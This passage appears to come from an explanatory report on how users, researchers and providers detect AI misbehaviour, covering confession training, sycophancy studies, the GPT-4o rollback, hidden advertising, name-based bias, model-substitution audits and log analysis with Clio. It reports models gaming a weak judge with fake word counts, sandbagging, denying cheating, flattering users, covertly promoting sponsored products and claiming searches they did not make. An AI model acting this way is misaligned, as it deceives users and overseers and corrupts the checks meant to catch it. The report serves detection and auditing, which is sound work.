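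In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its length, and the judge got worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same weak judge graded the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the published example, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact, but presented them as exact in the letter. It then admitted in its confession that the first sentence did not seem to have 12 words. A user who read only the letter would have had to count the words to check.

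Confession training has limits. Models were less likely to confess honestly when they had failed through confusion than when they had misbehaved on purpose. On a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in an evaluation), confessions seemed to get worse with training. Models admitted giving wrong answers but often did not admit doing so to avoid a consequence. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly and still not raise a problem nobody asked about. Monitors were often worse at detecting a hint's influence from confessions than from reasoning.

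*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then also admitted to hidden objectives. The paper's own method trains an extra set of weights to report honestly. These weights are switched off while the model does its ordinary work, so training them cannot change that work. In each case the developer controls the training and usually the question. A shop owner who types "Did you cheat?" into a chat window may get a less honest reply than a developer who requests a formal confession.

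### Admissions, denials and silence

A chatbot's admission is worth following up, especially if it is specific. If it says "I changed the expected weekend price in the test file," the owner can open the file and check. A vague apology after an accusation is much weaker evidence, because chatbots often reverse their position when users push back. A confident account of something done outside the conversation doesn't prove that it happened either. One chatbot falsely told a user that it had reported their conversation.

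An agent's denial that it cheated is usually weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose an agent cheats on 8 tasks in 100, as Gemini 4 Neon did in Gray Swan's test, admits a quarter of its cheating when asked, and never confesses falsely. If the owner asked after each of 100 tasks, they would get two admissions and 98 denials, six of them false. A denial would therefore lower the chance that the agent had cheated only from 8% to about 6%. A denial would be good evidence from a model that admitted nearly all its cheating, but the owner would need someone else's tests to know that they had such a model.

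If a model's full reasoning is long and never mentions a possible influence, that is some evidence that the influence didn't affect the answer, at least for models that usually mention such things. Its absence from the final answer alone is very weak evidence, as the figures for GPT-OSS-120B show. Its absence from a summary is evidence of a strength somewhere between the two, and the user can't tell what the summary left out.

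A user who suspects their opinion swayed an answer can ask again in several new chats, some with the opinion and some without. If the answers differ consistently, the opinion affected them, whatever explanation the model gives. This test works only for influences the user can remove, which excludes the provider's hidden instructions and everything the model learned in training.

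## Flattery, persuasion and hidden advertising

Users can expose the influence of their own opinion on a reply by repeating the question in a new chat, but they have to think of doing it, and people seldom check a reply that seems fair and takes their side. Flattery, persuasion and advertising hidden in advice can all make a reply seem this way, so they weaken the judgement users need to detect them. Users often rate a flattering reply higher than an honest one, whereas a security hole in a booking page doesn't make the owner like the page more.

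### How flattery affects the user's judgement

Early tests of sycophancy mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied whether models approve of what users have done, which no reference book can settle. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of prompts:

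- **General requests for advice (3,027).** People endorsed the action described 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average.
- **Disputes from a Reddit forum (2,000).** Posters had asked whether they were in the wrong, and the forum had voted that they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- **Statements about harmful acts (6,560).** One proposed pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of the acts.

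Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a gap of 49 percentage points, since it is close to the average of the three results. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and current ones may have different rates.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight turns. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants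 wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so participants would have had to notice that it was missing to spot the problem.

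In one experiment, general wariness of AI did not protect people from flattery. Participants who were told that an AI had written a reply trusted it less than those who were told that a person had, but its flattery swayed them just as much. A neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce the effect on their judgement either.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more sure of themselves and how much came from criticism making them less sure.

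### How much flattery people want

Given a choice, many people pick the flattering system. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots built on the same model. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

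The same researchers assigned 1,364 people to use one of these chatbots for three weeks or to use none. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users could not notice such a small difference in their own lives and trace it to a chatbot, and the researchers could detect it only by comparing large groups.

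Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their decision. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

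Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the facts in the reply. Two of their results fit this explanation. People who used AI less than once a week, and so had less practice at discounting flattery, converged less in their views. A version of the chatbot prompted to flatter more also led to less convergence, though it did not leave people's views further apart than no chat did. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so users seem to like flattery only up to a point.

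The results can be reconciled because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compared one with a critical adviser. A chatbot can leave someone better informed than they would be alone but still give them worse advice than an honest reply would. Users can't judge how much worse the advice is, because they never see the honest reply. The studies also covered different topics, and a person is likely to want approval more when asking about a quarrel with a sister than about stocks and bonds.

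### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned the limits of user approval when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the episode.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response on several measures, including correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

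Before release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which use prepared prompts, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. Judging by their ratings and use, those who received the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to check specifically for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to these testers' unease and released the new version.

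The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

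The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had used as a reward. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice has improved. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. *Who's in Charge?* found that Claude users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations.

The episode is more encouraging about users' ability to notice a large change, although OpenAI mentions both user feedback and its own internal signals without saying which mattered more. The test group's approval is consistent with the later alarm. Suppose that in every 1,000 conversations, an update gets 50 extra thumbs-up and leads five users to complain about dangerous encouragement. The average rating would rise, and a small test might produce only a few complaints. A full release would produce thousands,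 and users could compare their experiences in public.

Users also remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. If the model had always flattered them this much, or had become more flattering over a year, they would have had no such contrast to alert them.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behavioural problems even when the A/B results looked good.

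### Why raters see flattery that users miss

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice a chatbot's flattery while working on a task. Twenty-four students with a basic knowledge of machine learning tried to repair two faulty prediction programs, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Each student used a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. Nobody told the students that the chatbots differed.

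Students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the flattering one, the latter statistically indistinguishable from none. In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots, five had noticed something else, such as formatting or tone, and only seven described anything like excessive agreement. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. They gave the correcting chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternatives and for how much the program had improved, so as a group they had sensed some of the difference in results. Several attributed the difference in results to their own prompts. One thought they had done worse with the flattering chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions.

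People in another study had much less trouble. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) developed a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic a chatbot is. Participants read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else, then said how far they agreed with eight statements about the chatbot, including "Showed excessive flattery" and "Disagreed with A's points". In one sample of 291 people, chatbots prompted to flatter scored 4.09 out of 5 on average, and those prompted to challenge the user scored 2.70.

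The gap is very large, at 2.32 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score for a flattering chatbot would exceed one for a challenging chatbot about 95% of the time. In another sample, with different conversations, the averages were closer but still far apart, at 3.94 and 2.92.

Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from whether participants were told what to look for. A reader who has to say whether a chatbot disagreed with the user will go back and look for disagreement. Bo and colleagues asked students only whether they had noticed any differences. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues supports this explanation. Its participants rated chatbots they had used themselves, and when the researchers asked directly about validation and challenge, their answers matched how the chatbots had been designed to behave. People can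 evidently recognise flattery aimed at themselves when asked directly about the chatbot's behaviour, at least in conversations about personal matters.

Other differences may have contributed. Bo and colleagues' students were repairing a program, and one explained that a person absorbed in their own thinking follows the same path without noticing. Rehani and colleagues' raters had no such task. Bo and colleagues also tried to vary only how readily the chatbot agreed, so their students had fewer obvious compliments to notice. A large difference between group averages also doesn't mean that each rater would have mentioned flattery unprompted. Giving everyone the same conversations, but showing only half the participants the specific questions beforehand, would help separate these explanations.

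People can know that chatbots flatter users and still fail to notice it. Twelve of the 24 students described real chatbots that gave inconsistent answers in order to agree with them, yet most of the group missed this behavior in the experiment. A student who noticed the agreement would still have had to work out whether it was deserved. This suggests that developers would do better to ask users whether the chatbot challenged anything they said than whether they liked the reply.

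### Persuasion inside a recommendation

Ads on a search page appear in their own place, so people can learn to skip them. A chatbot chooses which products to mention and writes the descriptions, so it can promote one by describing it warmly and adding caveats to the others.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how well this works. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so about 20% of participants would have chosen one by chance. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. The detection score in the table is the average share of each participant's guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

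| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

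The chat format alone made little difference to how many people chose a sponsored book, but instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled that share compared with the search page. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were about equally persuasive. Most people who used the openly persuasive chatbot failed to detect the bias because they never became suspicious. Only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the right books.

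The warning and labels roughly doubled people's scores for detecting promotion, but the fall in sponsored choices was small enough that it could be due to chance. Some people may have seen the label and wanted the book anyway, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

The chatbots rarely lied. They gave sponsored books more superlatives and longer descriptions, and described the others flatly or with caveats. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives in these ways. Checking the facts about the chosen book would seldom have exposed the bias, because much of it was in how the chatbot described the books the person rejected. Anyone who could read the chatbot's instructions would have seen the bias immediately.

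The harm in this experiment was small. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom a chatbot had persuaded were as likely as the others to keep it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. The researchers had asked participants not to look books up online, though real shoppers could. Bad advice about a loan or an insurance policy would cost far more than bad advice about an e-book, but the study did not test such choices.

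Users can sometimes protect themselves from hidden advertising without detecting it. Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 models would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when their instructions gently favoured it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up, tested four short requests that a passenger could add to the conversation. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. A table of flights puts the prices side by side, which makes a bad recommendation easy to see. It would probably help less with novels or therapists, whose quality is harder to compare in a table.

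There is less evidence about political slant, and it deals more with whether chatbots change people's views than with whether people notice the slant. Conlon and Schwardmann describe work by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues. Standard models had no effect on attitudes, but models prompted to agree or disagree more strongly sometimes did. Slant may be hardest to notice for people who share it. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues called a chatbot objective when it agreed with their view of a quarrel, and voters might well do the same when a chatbot agrees with their party.

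### Advertising in chatbots people use

Researchers were testing hidden advertising before ChatGPT carried any advertisements. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers and tried it on 179 people. Even with a notice disclosing the advertising, about 49% did not spot any advertisements. Participants found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than answers with none. Once they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

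ChatGPT's advertisements are easier to recognise. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* describes a box marked "sponsored", much like those on social media, and Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the advertisements would appear below the chatbot's answers. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026 for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

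Advertisements have since become common in ChatGPT. The search-marketing firm SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts and found advertisements on 25% to 30% of the commercial ones (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). In October, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing another format, which appears while ChatGPT processes a prompt (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

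Users can see a labelled ad but can't tell whether the advertiser's money has affected the answer above it. OpenAI promises that answers remain "independent and unbiased". The experiments with books and flights show what a chatbot can do when its operator tells it to promote something, but they give no reason to think that OpenAI does this. Most people in the book experiment didn't notice the promotion, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't do it.

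An outside tester could ask ChatGPT for the same recommendation hundreds of times, from accounts with advertisements and accounts without, and count how often each advertiser's product comes up. If OpenAI favoured advertisers in every account, this comparison would not show it. To detect that, the tester would need to know when each company began to advertise, or to see ChatGPT's instructions and training rewards.

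Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit, published in August 2026, in which researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing different kinds of users. Those representing people on lower incomes were more likely to receive advertisements, a pattern that no user could have found from their own account alone.

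## Unequal treatment and unannounced model changes

The audit of ChatGPT's advertisements needed 91 accounts because the pattern lay in the differences between them. Unequal answers are just as hard to see from one account. Suppose a chatbot tells Brian to ask for a 12% pay rise and tells Ashley, who has the same job and record, to ask for 6%. Ashley's advice is polite and plausible, and her conversation doesn't show Brian's figure. An expert who read only her conversation might think the advice was cautious but would have no way to tell that Brian got different advice.

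Customers have a similar problem when a company advertises one model and serves another. They see only the reply they got, and to detect the substitution they would need to compare it with the reply the advertised model would have given.

### Changing only the name

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes a test from 2024 that supplies the missing answer. It works in four steps:

1. Take a request of the kind people send to ChatGPT.
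2. Generate one response for a user with a name more common among women and another for a user with a name more common among men, and change nothing else. Do the same with names associated with different racial and ethnic groups.
3. Have a second model compare many such pairs, describe how they differ and judge whether the differences reflect harmful stereotypes.
4. Have people judge some of the same material, and check how often they agree with the model.

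In one example, a request for five simple projects for "ECE" produced ideas for early childhood education when the user had a woman's name and for electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's name. To either user, the response would have looked like a sensible guess at an ambiguous abbreviation.

The study covered 66 tasks and six models. OpenAI found no difference in overall quality between groups, and judged that fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. The grader's ratings matched people's more than 90% of the time for gender but less often for race, so the results on race are less certain. OpenAI also notes that many users never give a name, and that other information about them probably affects the answers.

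OpenAI still uses a version of this test. For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, it ran more than 600 prompts in conversations that open with the user giving a male or female name, and GPT-4o rated the responses. OpenAI had picked prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed high rates of bias. It considers them about ten times harder than ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias users would meet. The estimate depends on the factor of ten still holding for a newer model, and prompts chosen for an old model's biases may miss new ones.

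### What the model knows besides a name

People reveal a lot about themselves in how they write. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 variants of real writing requests that differed in how fluent the English was, and gave them to 34 models with downloadable weights. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests but did not copy misspellings. The overall quality of the answers differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. A test that changes only the names in a prompt would not detect this difference. Users may miss it too, because the answers resemble their own writing.

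Many chatbots also have a memory that stores facts and preferences from earlier conversations and adds them to later ones. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that putting a user profile in memory significantly changed scores on tests of emotional understanding in 11 of 15 models, usually for the worse.

The evidence on which remembered facts about a user affect a model's answers has changed. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) described the user to three models before asking factual questions. On one set of questions, all three were less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from users described as less educated and foreign, compared with 0.03% for GPT-4.

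*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested newer models by adding a single line to memory stating that the user spoke English as a second language, had dyslexia, had a low income or had left school at 15. It measured how often answers left out information that mattered to the user's decision. The researchers had predicted an increase of at least ten percentage points for Gemini and DeepSeek, but the largest they found was eight, and most were small enough to be due to chance. The two studies used different questions and measures, so this result does not establish that models have become fairer.

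Stored preferences, such as one for brief answers, did far more harm, raising the share of Gemini's answers that left out something important from 16% to 64%. A long memory without such a preference raised it to 40%. Someone who asked for short answers about recipes in March is unlikely to connect that request with a warning missing from an answer about a loan in November.

Satisfaction scores may not reveal the effects of personalisation. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people used a chatbot over several sessions and rated it about equally appropriate and competent whether or not it was personalised. A better test is to ask the same question several times with memory on and several times with it off, if the product allows it, though this won't show what the chatbot tells other people.

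### How many answers a fair comparison needs

A chatbot's replies vary even when the name stays the same, so one pair of different answers is weak evidence of bias. Suppose that 5% of one group's answers are poor, and 6% of another's. A tester wants to detect this gap with the two usual safeguards. The first is a significance level of 5%, which means that if the groups were treated alike, the test would report a difference only one time in 20. The second is a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The number of responses needed from each group is approximately

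n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of poor answers, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.05 and 0.06, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 8,100

The tester should then expect about 405 poor answers in one group and 486 in the other. A person who asked three questions a day would need more than seven years to collect 8,100 answers, and they would all belong to one group. Larger gaps take far fewer answers to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430 answers per group.

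Grading mistakes increase the number of responses the tester needs. If the grader catches 80% of poor answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the measured rates become 8.75% and 9.5%, and the tester needs about 23,100 responses per group.

Using the same prompts for both names can reduce the number of responses needed, since hard prompts then affect both equally. Suppose that on 98 of every 100 prompts, either both names get a poor answer or neither does. The results differ on only the other two, so the measured gap has much less random variation. About 1,600 pairs would then be enough, or 3,200 responses instead of 16,200.

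Testers who check many tasks also have to allow for false alarms. Even if a model treated everyone alike, someone who tested 66 tasks separately at the 5% level would expect about three "significant" differences.

### Is this the model the customer paid for?

Many companies sell access to the same downloadable models. A provider can save money by compressing the weights, which means storing each number less precisely, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. It can also change settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Sometimes quality drops by accident, as with the faults that affected Claude in 2025 and 2026.

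If outsiders can download the advertised model, they can run it themselves and compare. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked both an API and a reference copy to continue 25 short passages, and collected an average of ten continuations of each passage from each source. Their test lines up two continuations of the same passage and counts the positions at which they match. It then calculates

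distance = average match within the reference sample + average match within the API sample − 2 × average match between the samples

If both samples come from the same model with the same settings, an API continuation should match a reference continuation about as often as two reference continuations match each other. The distance will then be close to zero. To find out how large the distance can get by chance, the tester compares the reference model with itself many times.

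In trials with known changes, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compression and watermarking (hidden statistical marks that identify text as machine-made). It detected light retraining more than half the time. It nearly always distinguished models from different families, but had only 75% power to distinguish the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. It had low power to detect the mildest compression, from 32 bits per number to 16.

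Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by a particular provider, in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave different outputs from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed; the paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication. A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but a harmless setting could cause the difference. On programming problems, larger distances between outputs correlated moderately with larger differences in accuracy.

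Honest variation of this kind makes cheating harder to prove. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) considers a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Its test measures how improbable each reply is under the advertised model, relative to that model's typical output. It then adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch as a whole looks normal, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, and counts the replies that are still far too improbable. For long replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the provider fails the test if there are more than five such replies in 200.

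The test wrongly failed ordinary honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits, and 200 requests cost less than 16 cents. Mei and colleagues also adapted two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same range of honest settings. With 200 requests and short replies, neither detected a provider that used a different model for 10% of the requests. The table shows how often the new test detected substitution when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

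| Model that secretly answered 10% of requests | Detected with short replies | Detected with long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The previous release of the same model is the hardest substitute to detect, and a provider could plausibly use it. With long replies, the version from the developer's platform went undetected in at least 93% of audits even when it answered a quarter of the requests. Endpoints with heavily compressed weights almost always passed when replies were short. But an endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. A customer who gets a failing result therefore has good reason to ask the provider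 about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

A dishonest provider can also try to evade detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes how a provider could recognise unusual test queries and send them to the genuine model. Testers can make this harder by using prompts that look like ordinary requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could mix genuine and substitute replies at random to make the substitution harder to detect.

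None of these comparisons works directly for GPT or Claude, because outsiders have no reference copy to run. They can save replies from the API and compare them with replies a month later, which may show that something changed, but not what changed or whether the first batch came from the advertised model. People who use only the chat window can check even less. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that they usually can't control how the system samples its replies or see its internal logs.

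### Comparing accounts without the provider's logs

Researchers can create the missing comparison with scripted test accounts, often called sock puppets. They might open 200 accounts, give half a history of questions in fluent English and half the same questions in less fluent English, then use all 200 to ask about a rent dispute. They know how the accounts differ because they made them.

Scripted accounts, however, may not behave like people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that accounts that follow fixed rules can be too predictable, and proposes having AI agents run them instead. Results may also be hard to reproduce and go out of date quickly, as *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found when it tried to repeat earlier audits with scripted accounts. Researchers who invent identities may also run into legal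 trouble, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes.

Volunteers can test models using accounts with real histories. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts and return the answers. They also sent the prompts to the same models through the API, with no memory. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but 35% of the time in people's accounts.

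Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to personalisation. Some of the difference could come from the apps' system prompts, which the API doesn't include, and comparing the same accounts with memory on and off would help separate the two effects. Whatever the cause, a test through the API would have been a poor guide to what users saw. The researchers also tried simulated users. On the recommendation questions, those with an invented profile tended to get even more varied answers than real people did, so scripted accounts need checking against real ones.

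Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 prompts because volunteers dropped out of longer surveys. At one answer per person, even 800 volunteers would fall far short of the 16,200 responses needed to tell 5% from 6%. People can also donate old conversations, and some who became delusional while using chatbots have done so, but two donors have rarely asked the same question in the same words.

A provider can take a large random sample of real conversations, change the name or delete one remembered fact, regenerate the replies and count the differences, which neither method can do. It can also look up which model answered a particular customer on a given day, and with what settings and memories. An outsider can only estimate this from the text.

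Providers could share some of this ability. Wang and colleagues ask them to give researchers anonymised or realistic synthetic user profiles and to explain how personalisation works. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies that build products on these models should disclose information about their users and personalisation, and test for unfairness themselves. The logs also have gaps, because a provider often doesn't know a user's race or schooling, and a first name is only a rough guide to either.

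## Rare failures and the analysis of conversation logs

A provider's logs can also reveal failures too rare for most users to encounter. One example is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for the answer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses.

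### The chance of meeting a rare failure

If a failure occurs in a share p of responses, the chance that a user meets it at least once in n responses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here 1 − p is the chance that one response is free of the failure, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n are. With p = 0.000352 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 30%. About seven in ten people with a thousand responses each would therefore see no calculator hacking, while a provider with a million responses would expect about 352 cases. The table applies the formula to three of the rates that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4.

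| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 responses | Chance in 100 responses | Chance in 1,000 | Chance in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true something its own reasoning indicates is not | 322.3 | 28% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 3.5% | 30% | 97% |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 0.4% | 4% | 31% |

The formula holds only if every response carries the same risk, which is false for the last row. If one response in 500 went to somebody who had mentioned self-harm, and all the failures occurred in those responses, their failure rate would be 1.85%, or about one in 54, and everybody else's risk would be zero. Users also may not notice a failure when they meet one. For example, a person who gets the right total from a model that pretended to look it up has little reason to investigate.

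If a tester sees no failures in n responses, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three. It follows from the formula because, at a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. Ruling out a rate of 0.003% or higher with this confidence takes about 100,000 responses without a failure. A user asking three questions a day would need about 91 years to get that many responses, and would have to be able to recognise every failure.

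OpenAI used almost the same threshold when it searched GPT-5.4's conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, but it needed about 700,000 conversations. It assumed that its search would reliably find a behaviour only if the sample contained at least ten examples, and it allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

### How providers analyse logs without reading them

Nobody could read a million conversations, and most users wouldn't want anyone to try. Anthropic gives the job to language models, using a system called Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

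1. **Summarise.** A model notes what each conversation is about and leaves out private details.
2. **Cluster.** Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar lists.
3. **Suppress small groups.** The system discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, because describing it might identify somebody.
4. **Describe and check.** A model writes a title and short summary for each remaining group, and a further check removes groups whose summaries contain private information.
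5. **Count.** Analysts see how large each group is and can compare groups, for instance by how often the model refused.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio can also find patterns that nobody thought to look for, or that aren't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines.

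Discarding small groups of conversations protects privacy but can hide rare failures. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this trade-off by planting made-up email addresses and other traceable text in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted from conversations, planted text leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained it. Publishing only groups of at least 25 conversations and deleting anything that looked like an identifier stopped the leaks, but cut the number of published groups by 41%. A new fault that affected ten people might well have been in one of the missing groups.

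Analysts who already know what they are looking for can have a model check every conversation for it and publish only the total, but small totals are imprecise. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from one week. In about 0.01% of conversations in the United States, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke its election rules. In a sample of that size, 0.002% is at most about five conversations. A count of five is compatible with a true average anywhere from two to twelve, so it gives the scale of the problem but would not reveal a doubling.

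### How often chatbots could disempower users

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, used Clio to look for three kinds of harm: users forming false beliefs, handing over their moral judgements, and handing over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages exactly as Claude wrote them. The researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", because a transcript seldom shows whether any harm followed.

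A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe potential of each kind appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone seeking relationship advice.

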